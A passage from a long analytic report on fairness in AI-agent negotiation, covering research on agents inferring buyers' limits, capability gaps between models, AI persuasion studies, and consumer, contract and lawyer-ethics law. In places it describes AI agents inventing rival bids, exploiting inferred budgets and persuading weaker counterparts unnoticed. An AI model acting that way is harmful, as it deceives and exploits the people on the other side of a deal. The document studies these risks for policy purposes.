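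Offers can reveal a limit too. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a customer with a secret budget of $3,000 for health insurance. Her agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking increases reveal the budget. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets from $2,000 to $8,000 and trained three ordinary prediction programs on the offers, their timing and the outcomes. The programs' estimates were within about $300 of the budget in 82–83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average.

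Adding random noise to the offers cut this to 33–40%, while the share of successful negotiations fell from 97% to 90%. But the simulated agents raised their offers towards the budget by a fixed formula, so their budgets were probably easier to infer than a person's would be. The programs had also learned only from offers without noise, so the defence might be weaker against a program trained on noisy offers.

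Language models have done this less well so far. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained over prices with a simulated counterpart and stated their beliefs about its limit, its urgency and how aggressive it was. Their combined error ranged from 0.21 to 0.27, where 0 is perfect. Among the leading models, the error stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, so they weren't learning much. Most of the error was about aggressiveness, and the models judged limits more accurately.

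More accurate beliefs didn't reliably produce better prices. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but captured 60% of the surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a similar pattern. Models often identified what the other side wanted well before the end of a negotiation, but the final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price.

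This may not protect buyers for long. When Zhang and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.7 the counterpart's actual limit, urgency and stance, the model did as well as the best strategy they had computed. Telling it only the exact probabilities closed 1% of the gap between its usual results and that strategy's. So a strong model could use a limit it was sure of, at least against this simulator. The informed models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study couldn't, perhaps because the other side opened so boldly. All of these models are older than the best ones now available.

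An agent can also extract a large share of the surplus without ever stating an estimate. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The most successful models opened far from their own limits and conceded in measured steps. A seller doing this starts high and comes down slowly, so buyers with high limits tend to accept early and pay more, while others hold out for a lower price. The best model got the largest share of the surplus and the most deals.

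### May the agent use what it infers?

Suppose the seller's agent works out from the buyer's messages that the buyer would pay up to $6,000. It can offer an equal split at $5,000 or hold out for $5,990. Any outcome standard based on the buyer's limit requires the agent to make this estimate, which the agent can also use to work out how much it could take.

The price also doesn't show whether the agent was trying to split the surplus equally or take more than half. An agent that charges $5,500 might be attempting an equal split but have mistakenly estimated the buyer's limit at $7,000. Or it might know that his limit is $6,000 and be taking 75% of the surplus. An equal split based on inferred limits also brings back the original problem. A buyer who can make his limit look $1,000 lower saves $500, so he would have to bargain as carefully with a fair agent as with a greedy one.

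Banning inference altogether isn't practical. A buyer who offers $5,300 has shown that he would pay at least that much, and no agent can bargain while ignoring his offers. Both sides know that offers reveal this information and can choose them accordingly. The buyer in the disclosure test who let slip that he needed a car by Monday couldn't choose his answer that way, because he didn't know it would affect the price.

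Banning personalised prices completely could also hurt the buyers with the lowest limits. Xie cites a field experiment by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, who estimated that personalised prices raised a company's expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut its customers' total surplus by 23%, even though more than 60% of the customers paid less.

A reasonable compromise is to let the agent use personal information to lower its price but not to raise it. Suppose its standard price for a car is $5,200. If a buyer's messages suggest that he can't go above $4,900, the agent can offer him the car for $4,500, and both sides gain from a sale they would otherwise have lost. A buyer who would pay $6,000 still gets the car for $5,200, whatever he has said about Monday. A seller could make this easier to verify by having one program talk to buyers and another set prices, and proving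 that the second never received private details except to grant a discount.

Buyers could abuse the rule by pleading poverty, which would cost the seller money. The seller could abuse it by setting a standard price of $6,500 and then "discounting" it to $5,900 for a buyer willing to pay $6,000. The standard price therefore has to come from a source the agent doesn't control, such as recent sales of similar cars.

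## Can the process be fair when the AI is far more capable than the person?

An AI agent may be much better at working out a buyer's limit from his messages than he is at working out the seller's. The four-part process standard doesn't mention this kind of skill. It assumes that a buyer who has the truth, clear terms, enough time and equal information can look after himself. That is plausible when two people haggle over a used car, but less so when the buyer is haggling with a program that doesn't tire and was trained on more sales contracts than a person could read.

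Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists some differences between AI agents and people. Agents can work for longer, take in large bodies of information instantly and draw on broader knowledge than any person has. They are also prone to confabulation (presenting invented details as facts). Even so, several of their strengths are useful in bargaining.

### Knowledge, drafting, speed and patience

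Suppose the agent selling the car has records of 3,000 recent sales and the buyer has looked at four adverts. Even if the agent shared these records, the buyer couldn't do much with them in an evening. The agent can find the thirty most similar cars in seconds, and a single figure, such as their median price, would help the buyer more than the whole file. Equal information can therefore remove most of the agent's advantage, but only if somebody puts it in a form the buyer can use and the agent doesn't pick the thirty cars to suit the seller.

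Clear terms deal with the clause on page nine that makes the buyer liable for an old repair bill, but they don't help with a clause that he understands and a lawyer would have asked to change. For example, the contract might say, "If you cancel for any reason, you lose your $500 deposit." The buyer may understand this without noticing that it lacks an exception in case the car fails an inspection, which a lawyer would want.

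Time to decide protects the buyer from an agent that replies within seconds and expects him to do the same. But the agent's speed also lets it negotiate with 200 other people while the buyer thinks. If one of them offers $5,400, the seller's limit rises from $4,000 to $5,400, and only $600 of the $2,000 surplus is left to divide. The agent can honestly tell the buyer about this offer. The buyer could look for other sellers too, but contacting 200 would take him weeks.

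Extra time does even less about patience. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining, two sides who know each other's limits take turns to propose a division of the surplus, and each round of delay makes any gain worth less to them. Suppose a round of delay costs the buyer 10% of his gain, because haggling eats up his evenings, and costs the seller only 1%, because the agent does the haggling. Let *x* be the seller's share when the agent makes the offer and *y* the buyer's share when he makes it. The agent only has to offer the buyer what he could get by waiting a round and making his own offer, so 1 − *x* = 0.9*y*. By the same reasoning, 1 − *y* = 0.99*x*. Together these give

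*x* = (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.917,

so the price is $4,000 + 0.917 × $2,000, or about $5,835. If delay cost both sides 1%, the price would be about $5,005.

The buyer in this model knows everything the agent knows, hears no lies and can take as long as he likes, but he gets only 8% of the surplus. The model exaggerates what an agent adds, since a seller who needs money this week is impatient no matter who negotiates for him. Even so, the four-part standard clearly doesn't remove an advantage that comes from being more patient.

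### Persuasion without lies

An honest agent can still choose which true facts to mention, in what order, and how strongly to recommend a deal. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of how much such recommendations matter. Fifty professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At points that required expert judgement, the researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. With two options, they would have chosen it about half the time if the agent had no influence.

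The analysts were experts working in their own field, and most people who buy a used car know less about cars than an analyst knows about statistics. But the agent was the analysts' own assistant, and a buyer has more reason to be suspicious of an agent that works for the seller. The trial also compared one recommendation with another, not an agent with a human adviser, so it can't show that the agent was more persuasive than a trusted colleague would have been. It does show that an agent can strongly influence a decision without lying, and a ban on deception wouldn't prevent that.

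### People and programs in the same game

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared how people and programs bargain on the same problem. Each of the three players started with ten chips of every colour. Everyone valued a green chip at $0.50, but each player had private values for the other colours, from $0.10 to $1.00. The players took turns proposing swaps until each had made three proposals. The 216 human participants received their gains as a bonus.

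The researchers then gave the same starting positions to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to *Bayesian agents*, programs written for the game. A Bayesian agent started with every set of values the other players might have and ruled out those that the players' decisions contradicted. It then proposed the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

The Bayesian agents realised 74–80% of the possible gains, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o realised 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%. With three colours, GPT-4o got 62% and people 59%, but they traded in very different ways:

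- People mostly proposed swapping similar numbers of chips, and other people often refused.
- GPT-4o tended to give more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss to itself, and other copies of it usually accepted.
- Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the others frequently refused.

People played only with people, and each kind of program played only with its own kind, so these percentages measure how much a whole group gained from trade. They don't show that the Bayesian agents won by being greedy, or how much one would take from a person. Qian and colleagues suggest that a greedier agent could easily exploit one as accommodating as GPT-4o, and that people might stop making fair offers if they repeatedly met greedy programs.

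The people could also judge fairness only by what they could see. Suppose two players both value green chips at $0.50, but one values blue chips at $0.45 and the other at $0.90. If the first player trades one blue chip for one green chip, the first gains $0.05 and the second gains $0.40. The swap looks even, but the second player gets 89% of the surplus. An agent that can estimate private values could propose many such one-for-one swaps and take the larger share each time.

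### When one side has a weaker agent

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested what happens when one side has a better negotiator. Nine language models bargained over 50 products, chosen from a list of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent saw the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer's agent saw the buyer's budget. To see the effect of unequal ability, the researchers compared seven pairings on 39 negotiations that all of them had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model:

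| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail | Average price compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
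| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

The two weakest buyers paid 2% more than the strong buyer and got only about half the discount. If a buyer stands to gain $1,000 from buying a $5,000 car, paying 2% more takes away $100, or a tenth of that gain. The price comparison also understates what weak sellers lost, because sellers have costs. If a dealer pays $25,000 for a car and sells it for $25,800 instead of $30,000, the price falls by 14% but the profit falls by 84%.

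The average price was over $1.4 million, so the homes largely determine the last column. More generally, the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the buyer's model against a GPT-3.5 seller shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer shifted it by up to 14.9 points.

Agents also made mistakes that had little to do with the other side's skill:

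- *Broken limits.* Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with less than 5% for each of the others. As sellers, the same two models also accepted prices below cost most often.
- *Overpayment.* Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller's agent asked what the budget was and the buyer's agent told it.
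- *Deadlock.* Some buyers, especially weaker models with small budgets, kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until the 30 rounds ran out.
- *Early settlement.* Agents bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and average discounts were almost 9 percentage points lower at one end of the range of budgets than at the other.

Both sides in these simulations could follow the same rules and still get very different results. The models used are now old, and newer ones may exceed their budgets less often. But a cheap model on somebody's phone could still face a much larger one on a company's servers, the situation that worries Zhu and colleagues.

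### Books at six offices

Project Deal showed that Anthropic's stronger model got better prices without the weaker side noticing. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled follow-up in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away. Each person had a short chat with Claude about what they like to read. An agent then pitched their book on an open trading floor, haggled, and tried to get one they would enjoy. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

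Colliander (2026) reports in the Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also supposed to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by about 0.12, six times as much. If the two effects add up, a considerate agent on Opus would beat a ruthless one on Haiku by about 0.10.

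Some of the considerate agents deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could get one, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report of a Financial Times story.

This suggests that an agent can show some concern for the other side without much loss to its principal. But the result may not apply to a car sale. People have different tastes in books, so a trade can suit both sides, and an agent that gives up its principal's first choice may still get a good second choice. When only the price of a car is at stake, any concession costs the principal money.

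In this market, giving everyone the same model would have changed the results much more than a rule against ruthlessness. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to make bargaining fair through instructions alone.

The agents' main weakness was not knowing enough about the people they represented. Each participant ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic considers that surprisingly good for a five-minute chat and attributes most of the market's shortfall to this missing information rather than to poor trading.

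### Equal rules or equal ability

A fair process between unequal parties can mean either of two things. A *thin* standard requires both sides to have the same documents and the same number of hours, while a *thick* standard requires them to have the same effective ability to use both. This seems to create a dilemma. Any seller can meet the thin standard, but it leaves the agent's advantage in place. The thick standard would remove the advantage, but apparently only by making the agent bargain below its ability. Since that would limit how much the agent can win, the thick standard would in effect be an outcome standard.

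The experiments mostly support this criticism of the thin standard. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the agents took turns under the same rules and each had one private number, but the stronger model still got the better price. In Rubinstein's model, the buyer gets 8% with complete information and unlimited time.

But thin rules can reduce the advantage of skill. Suppose a seller would accept $4,000 for a car, and similar cars nearby cost $5,000. A buyer who doesn't know that might pay up to $6,000, so the seller's agent has $2,000 to bargain over. Once he knows the local price, he won't pay much more than $5,000 however well the agent argues, which leaves about $1,000 to bargain over. A price comparison would therefore protect him better than an extra week to read the contract, but it would do little for a buyer who has nothing to compare with.

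A developer could try to meet the thick standard by restricting an agent's methods without limiting its prices. For example, it could allow the agent only three offers and one message a day. The agent could still sell the car for $5,900. But the developer would have to run trial sales to find out whether the limits had made the agent and the buyer equally able. If the agent took 70% of the surplus on average, the developer would have to weaken it until it took 50%, which would mean adjusting the agent to produce a particular division.

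The dilemma holds for a handicap that somebody adjusts until the results are equal, but not for fixed limits on an agent's methods, which don't guarantee equal ability. Any handicap also raises a problem of loyalty. A seller who thinks he is getting the agent's best effort has reason to complain if the developer has secretly weakened the agent.

A third possibility is to require *sufficient* ability rather than equal ability. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing as much as her surgeon, as long as she understands what it involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Similarly, a car buyer needs to know the car's condition, what he will owe, roughly what similar cars cost, and what he will do if he refuses. A buyer who knows all this is unlikely to sign a deal that leaves him worse off, even if the agent is far cleverer than he is.

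A buyer with sufficient ability can make a sound decision and still get a small share of the surplus. He may correctly judge that paying $5,900 is better than having no car, even though a stronger negotiator would have paid $5,000. A fair process can therefore give him an informed choice without holding the agent back, but it can't also guarantee him half the surplus unless someone compensates for the difference in skill or makes skill matter less.

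### Unequal skill among people

One reply is that people already bargain with others who are more skilled than they are. A dealer who sells 300 cars a year bargains with people who buy one every eight years, and few of them think his experience makes the sale unfair. Barristers, estate agents and antique dealers all earn a living partly by being better at something than the people they deal with.

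Superior skill isn't wrong in itself, but cost limits how often people use skilled human negotiators. Few people would hire one at $200 an hour to gain $300 on a used car. An AI agent that costs only a few cents to run can make a serious effort in every sale, however small.

People also restrain themselves. Qian and colleagues' participants were mostly anonymous strangers with no reputation to protect, yet they tended to offer similar numbers of chips, and some said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. A good human negotiator may share that habit, but a program written to maximise its own gain won't unless somebody builds it in.

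People have made rules about unequal bargaining among themselves rather than simply tolerating gaps in skill. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers point out that American stockbrokers have to seek the best available price for their clients, and that brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams.

The comparison with dealers offers some hope, because car buyers were already at a disadvantage before AI and may now be able to get skilled negotiators of their own.

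### An agent for each side

Giving the buyer an agent could deal with all five advantages. The buyer's agent could search thousands of sales, ask for the missing exception to the deposit clause, contact 200 sellers, ignore flattery and wait as long as the seller's agent can. Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who helped run the competition between negotiating agents, thinks powerful models could help people who could never have afforded a representative. But Vaccaro also warns that differences in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to the people with the most resources.

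Giving the person a weak agent may not be enough to make the process fair. Anthropic reports that in Project Deal, items sold for an average of $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The two groups of deals didn't involve exactly the same items, so some of the difference may not be due to the models. But the difference fits the pattern in Zhu and colleagues' simulations.

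People may not choose the best agent even if they can afford it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) note that demand for AI agents in markets depends on how users trade off better decisions against less effort. Someone who mainly wants to get a car purchase over with might pick the most convenient agent, and may never find out if it overpays by $300.

Licensing could set a minimum standard. According to Colliander, the Project Swap researchers suggest that AI agents may need certification like that of human brokers, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client. Based on the mistakes in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, the certification exam could check whether an agent stays within a budget, keeps it secret, and stops when the seller won't concede. The client test could work like the book rankings, with a pass mark well above 61%.

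*Loyal Agent Evals*, a prototype legal test of loyalty, includes 40 scenarios about an agent's duties as a consumer's *fiduciary*, someone who must put a client's interests first.

However, a licence wouldn't make agents equal. It would keep agents that exceed their budgets off the market, but a buyer whose agent barely passed could still face the best model available. An agent would also owe its duty to get the best price only to its own client, so when the seller has a licensed agent and the buyer has none, that duty leaves the buyer worse off.

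### Advice, delay and explanation

An independent adviser can help a buyer without negotiating for him. A mechanic who inspects the gearbox, or a program that checks the price and contract, reduces the agent's advantage in knowledge and drafting. Either one also gives the buyer a second opinion when the agent is persuasive. But paying $200 for advice makes little sense if it can save him at most $150.

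The adviser also has to be independent. If people follow an assistant's recommendation as readily as the analysts followed Claude Code's, a good adviser could protect them from nearly any sales pitch, but one that takes a commission from the dealership would persuade them on its behalf.

A *cooling-off period* lets the buyer cancel after signing. Some laws already give consumers this right for certain purchases. If he signs for $5,900 on Friday and can cancel until Monday, he has the weekend to get over the agent's charm. If he finds a similar car for $5,000 in that time, he can cancel or offer less. But a buyer who doesn't check other prices will probably feel the same on Monday as he did on Friday. The seller also can't safely spend the money or turn away other buyers for three days, and he may raise his price to make up for it.

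The agent could also have a duty to keep explaining the contract until the buyer understands it. It might ask him to say in his own words who pays if the gearbox fails, and hold back the contract until he gets it right. This is a better test of understanding than a signature, and an agent can easily answer the same question five times. The duty would remove much of the agent's advantage in drafting the contract.

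But an explanation from the seller's agent is also another chance to persuade, and forty patient explanations in one night would harass the buyer as much as forty sales messages. The duty to explain would work better if the buyer could stop at any time and get the explanation elsewhere.

### Making skill matter less

A posted price removes most of the need to bargain. If the agent offers the car to everyone at $5,200, the buyer only has to decide whether it is worth that much to him, given the alternatives. He doesn't have to match the agent's patience or resist its arguments about what he should pay. The agent can still use its knowledge to choose a profitable price. If it calculated a separate price for each customer, much of the problem would return. Like a benchmark price, a posted price prevents some sales that would benefit both sides.

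Sealed bids remove the advantages of persuasion, patience and speed, but skill can still matter. In the double auction that sold the car for $5,000, the buyer bid less than his limit. A buyer who doesn't know the theory might bid his full limit of $6,000. If the seller still asked for $4,667, he would pay ($6,000 + $4,667) / 2, or about $5,333, which is $333 more because he bid honestly.

A *second-price auction* removes the need for bargaining skill when several people want the same car. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $6,000, $5,200 and $4,900, the winner pays $5,200. His own bid doesn't set the price, so he can't lower it by bidding less, and if he bids below $5,200 he loses a car he wanted at that price. If he bids more than the car is worth to him, he may have to pay more than it's worth. Each buyer therefore does best by bidding exactly what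 the car is worth to him, although he still has to judge the car. But if the seller's agent adds a false bid of $5,900, the winner pays $700 more, so even this auction needs a rule against inventing rival buyers.

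## What do the law and AI developers' own rules demand of a negotiator?

Inventing a rival offer can already count as fraud. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), a Massachusetts landlord told a tenant that someone else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises. The tenant agreed to pay the same amount and later sued, claiming that the offer had never existed. The state's highest court held that he had a case. An AI agent that tells a car buyer about a fictitious bid of $5,800 exposes the seller to the same kind of claim.

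The seller can't expect to avoid liability by blaming the program. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages.

General law applies to AI negotiators, though few rules are written specifically for them. According to the headline of a trade-press report on Project Deal, Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment, the legal frameworks for such deals don't exist. Colliander notes that Anthropic said much the same in April 2026. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The ordinary rules on fraud, unfair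 terms and consumer protection then apply to that contract.

### Unconscionable contracts

Courts rarely ask whether a price is fair. The main exception in American law is *unconscionability*, which lets a court refuse to enforce a contract or clause that was grossly unfair when the parties made the contract. The rule for sales of goods is in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. According to the official comment, the rule is meant to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to undo a bargain because one side was stronger.

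The law professor Arthur Leff thought the drafters of the Uniform Commercial Code had confused two complaints. In *Unconscionability and the Code* (1967), he used *procedural unconscionability* for what he called "bargaining naughtiness" and *substantive unconscionability* for evils in the contract itself. Courts still use both terms, which correspond roughly to a process standard and an outcome standard.

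The best-known case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods on credit from a shop in Washington, D.C. The contract spread each payment over everything she had bought, so she didn't fully own any of it until she had paid for all of it. By 1962 she had paid about $1,400 of some $1,800. She then fell behind on payments for a $514.95 stereo, and the shop tried to take back everything she had bought since December 1957. When the shop sold her the stereo, it knew she was raising seven children on $218 a month from the government.

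The appeal court described unconscionability as an "absence of meaningful choice" combined with terms that unreasonably favour the other party. It sent the case back to the trial court to find out whether Williams had a reasonable chance to understand the contract. The judges focused on the repossession clause and how she came to accept it, rather than on how she and the shop had divided the gains from the stereo sale.

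Some courts weigh the two parts on a *sliding scale*. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the Supreme Court of California required some of each, but held that the more oppressive a term is, the less evidence of a faulty process a court needs, and vice versa. Suppose page nine of the car contract makes the buyer liable for an unpaid repair bill. If the bill is $200, he might have to show that the agent hid the clause or rushed him past it. If it is $4,000, small print in difficult language might be enough. New York's highest court has gone further, saying that an exceptionally outrageous term can be unenforceable even if nothing went wrong in the bargaining.

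A price alone can occasionally be unconscionable. In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a couple on welfare agreed to pay a door-to-door salesman $900 for a freezer worth at most about $300. Credit charges, insurance and tax brought the total to $1,234.80. A New York court let them keep the freezer for the $619.88 they had already paid. The court relied heavily on the price, but it also considered the couple's limited means, which the seller knew about.

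A car buyer would have trouble using that case. Courts compare the price with what the goods are worth, not with either side's limit. If similar cars sell for $5,900, a buyer who paid $5,900 has no complaint under this doctrine, even though the seller gets 95% of the surplus. If similar cars sell for $5,000, the buyer paid only 18% too much, whereas a price three times the value would be $15,000. An honest agent could hardly sell the car for $15,000 to a buyer who knew what else was available, so an extreme price is also some evidence of a faulty process.

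### Consumer protection in the European Union

EU law separates prices from other terms more explicitly. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations. But a court can't use this test to decide whether the price is too high if the price term is in "plain intelligible language". The test also covers only terms that the consumer didn't negotiate individually, so it wouldn't apply to a haggled price for that reason either.

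A dealership in the EU can therefore charge €5,900 for the car without a court reviewing the price under this directive, but a court could strike out the repair clause and examine the deposit rule. The directive's list of suspect terms includes those that let a seller keep a consumer's money if the consumer cancels, but don't entitle the consumer to the same amount if the seller cancels. A court reviewing such a term would examine the content of the deal, but it would compare the parties' rights, not their gains.

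AI agents could weaken this protection. A salesperson usually can't rewrite page nine for each customer, so customers have no influence over it. If an agent can rewrite it, and the buyer gets his share of the repair bill reduced from 100% to 90%, the dealership could argue that he negotiated the clause individually and that the directive no longer covers it.

The requirement of plain language covers more than grammar. In *Kásler* (2014), a Hungarian couple had taken out a loan tied to the Swiss franc. The bank used one exchange rate to calculate how much they had borrowed and a less favourable one to calculate their repayments. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a term must be grammatically correct and must also let an average consumer work out what it would cost him. An agent that offers a car at "€5,900 plus the usual adjustments" would probably fail that test.

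Countries may also protect consumers more than the directive requires. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled that Spain could let its courts review even clearly worded price terms.

A second law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, covers the trader's conduct. It bans several of the tactics in the car example:

- making false claims, such as inventing a rival buyer, if they are likely to change an average consumer's decision;
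- leaving out information that he needs for an informed decision, such as the state of the gearbox;
- falsely claiming that an offer will lapse very soon, so that he decides at once;
- sending persistent and unwanted messages.

The last two are on a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The test for most others is whether they would probably lead the average consumer to make a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made. This resembles the disclosure test, except that it concerns a typical buyer rather than the particular one. Under the directive, it is also a sign of an aggressive practice if a trader knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgement. Needing a car by Monday is probably not serious enough. The directive doesn't require a dealership to reveal the lowest price it would accept.

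Since a reform in 2019, a trader selling at a distance also has to tell consumers when it has personalised a price through automated decision-making. This seems to cover an agent that infers a buyer's limit from his messages and prices the car accordingly. But the trader has to disclose only that it personalised the price, so the buyer won't know whether this cost him €50 or €900.

Consumers who buy at a distance can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. From June 2026, a newer amendment requires websites and apps to let them cancel online. The buyer may have to pay for returning the car and for any value it lost because he used it more than was needed to inspect it.

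Like any cooling-off period, this rule governs process but also affects the price, since a dealership that expects customers to keep looking has a reason not to charge far above the going rate. But the right doesn't apply if the buyer tries out the car at the dealership and signs the contract there.

All these rules protect consumers from businesses. If both the seller and the buyer are private individuals, as in Project Deal, they have to rely on general contract law, even if the seller's agent is far more capable than any car salesman.

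The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are talking to one, unless that is obvious. The act set August 2026 as the starting date for this duty. The rule should keep a buyer in the EU from mistaking an AI for an employee, as the BMW customer in Toronto did with Quinn.

The act also bans using manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and financial loss can count. They therefore combine a process test with a limited outcome test. An agent that deceives a poor family out of its savings could violate the act, but one that charms a well-paid buyer into paying €300 more probably wouldn't.

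The European Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The consultation on the Act, which closed in October 2025, covered manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. These subjects mostly concern how companies influence decisions. Rules on personalised pricing would come closest to regulating how the surplus is divided.

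### How much may a lawyer bluff?

Lawyers face the same conflict as a loyal agent, because they have to pursue a client's interests against somebody who isn't their client. Most US states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone other than the client. Under the official comment, estimates of price or value in a negotiation ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact, and neither do statements about what a party would accept to settle a claim.

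Under that comment, a seller's lawyer could say that her client won't accept less than $5,500 when she knows he would take $4,000. The association's ethics committee explained the limit in a 2006 opinion. A buyer may overstate his confidence that he can find other suppliers, because that exaggerates a bargaining position. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit costs $100 per employee when she knows it costs $20, because that misstates a fact on which the union may rely. A vague claim that plenty of people would want this car is like the buyer's exaggeration, and a made-up offer of $5,800 is closer to the false benefit cost.

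*Fairness Beyond the Adversary System* (Hollander-Blumoff, 2017) argues that the comment makes the rule even less clear. Lawyers can disagree about which statements are misleading and which facts are material, and they have few other rules for negotiation besides bans on threats and duress.

Some lawyers wanted the rules to demand much more. Judge Alvin Rubin argued in 1975 that a lawyer should negotiate honestly and in good faith, and should refuse a result unconscionably unfair to the other party. The second duty is an outcome standard. A 1980 draft of the Model Rules would have required lawyers to be fair to the other participants in a negotiation and forbidden them to conclude an unconscionable agreement. The American Bar Association left both requirements out of the rules it adopted in 1983.

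The law professor James J. White opposed strict rules in *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980). He argued that misleading an opponent about one's settling point is essential to negotiating. He also thought a strict rule would mainly handicap the lawyers who obeyed it, because lawyers negotiate in private and can break such a rule without much risk.

White's first point holds only if both sides know the convention, and a private buyer may not. Lax and Sebenius set the same condition for acceptable lies. White's second point is weaker for AI agents, which can keep a record of every message.

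Hollander-Blumoff focuses on whether the other side feels fairly treated. Based on her study of law students' negotiations, she recommends that lawyers focus on being courteous and letting each other speak, while also trying to be trustworthy and appear neutral. This is partly strategic, because lawyers recommend a settlement more warmly when the process seems fair. She also thinks that people value fair treatment for its own sake, and that it makes the legal system more legitimate.

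Her norms wouldn't settle the argument about bluffing. The students' deceptions weren't significantly related to how fair their opponents found the talks, so a lawyer could follow her advice on courtesy and still bluff successfully. She also assumes, without direct evidence, that a lawyer who feels fairly treated passes that impression on to the client.

The law also provides a standard for the outcome of a legal dispute. If a court would probably award $50,000, a settlement of $5,000 looks wrong even if the lawyers were polite. Hollander-Blumoff wants settlements to stay roughly in line with what the law would give people. But the students found the process less fair when either side discussed the likely result of arbitration, so a lawyer who tries to keep the outcome fair may make the process feel less fair.

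She suggests that lawyers discuss such benchmarks with their own clients beforehand and keep them in mind during the talks without arguing about them. Alternatively, a judge could lead a settlement conference with the clients present and explain the law to both sides. That would cost more and take longer, and some lawyers would resent having less freedom to choose their tactics.

The first suggestion works when each side has a lawyer who knows the law. A car buyer on his own has nobody to tell him the benchmark, so an agent that kept quiet about comparable prices to make the conversation more pleasant would leave him worse off.

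### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes Claude's *principals* from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use those products. One of its examples of a non-principal is an AI agent that negotiates with Claude on behalf of a different person. The constitution says Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side of a negotiation, but "without representing their interests".

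These are the main duties that bear on the other side of a bargain:

| Duty | Standard | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|
| Don't lie or actively deceive | Process | No invented rival and no false "lowest price" |
| Don't manipulate | Process | No tricks that exploit a buyer's psychological weaknesses |
| Be considerate | Process | No insults, and no forty messages in a night |
| Volunteer helpful information | Process, but a weak duty | Probably mention the worn gearbox |
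| Weigh harm to other people | Outcome | Don't help to sell him a car that leaves him $1,400 worse off |

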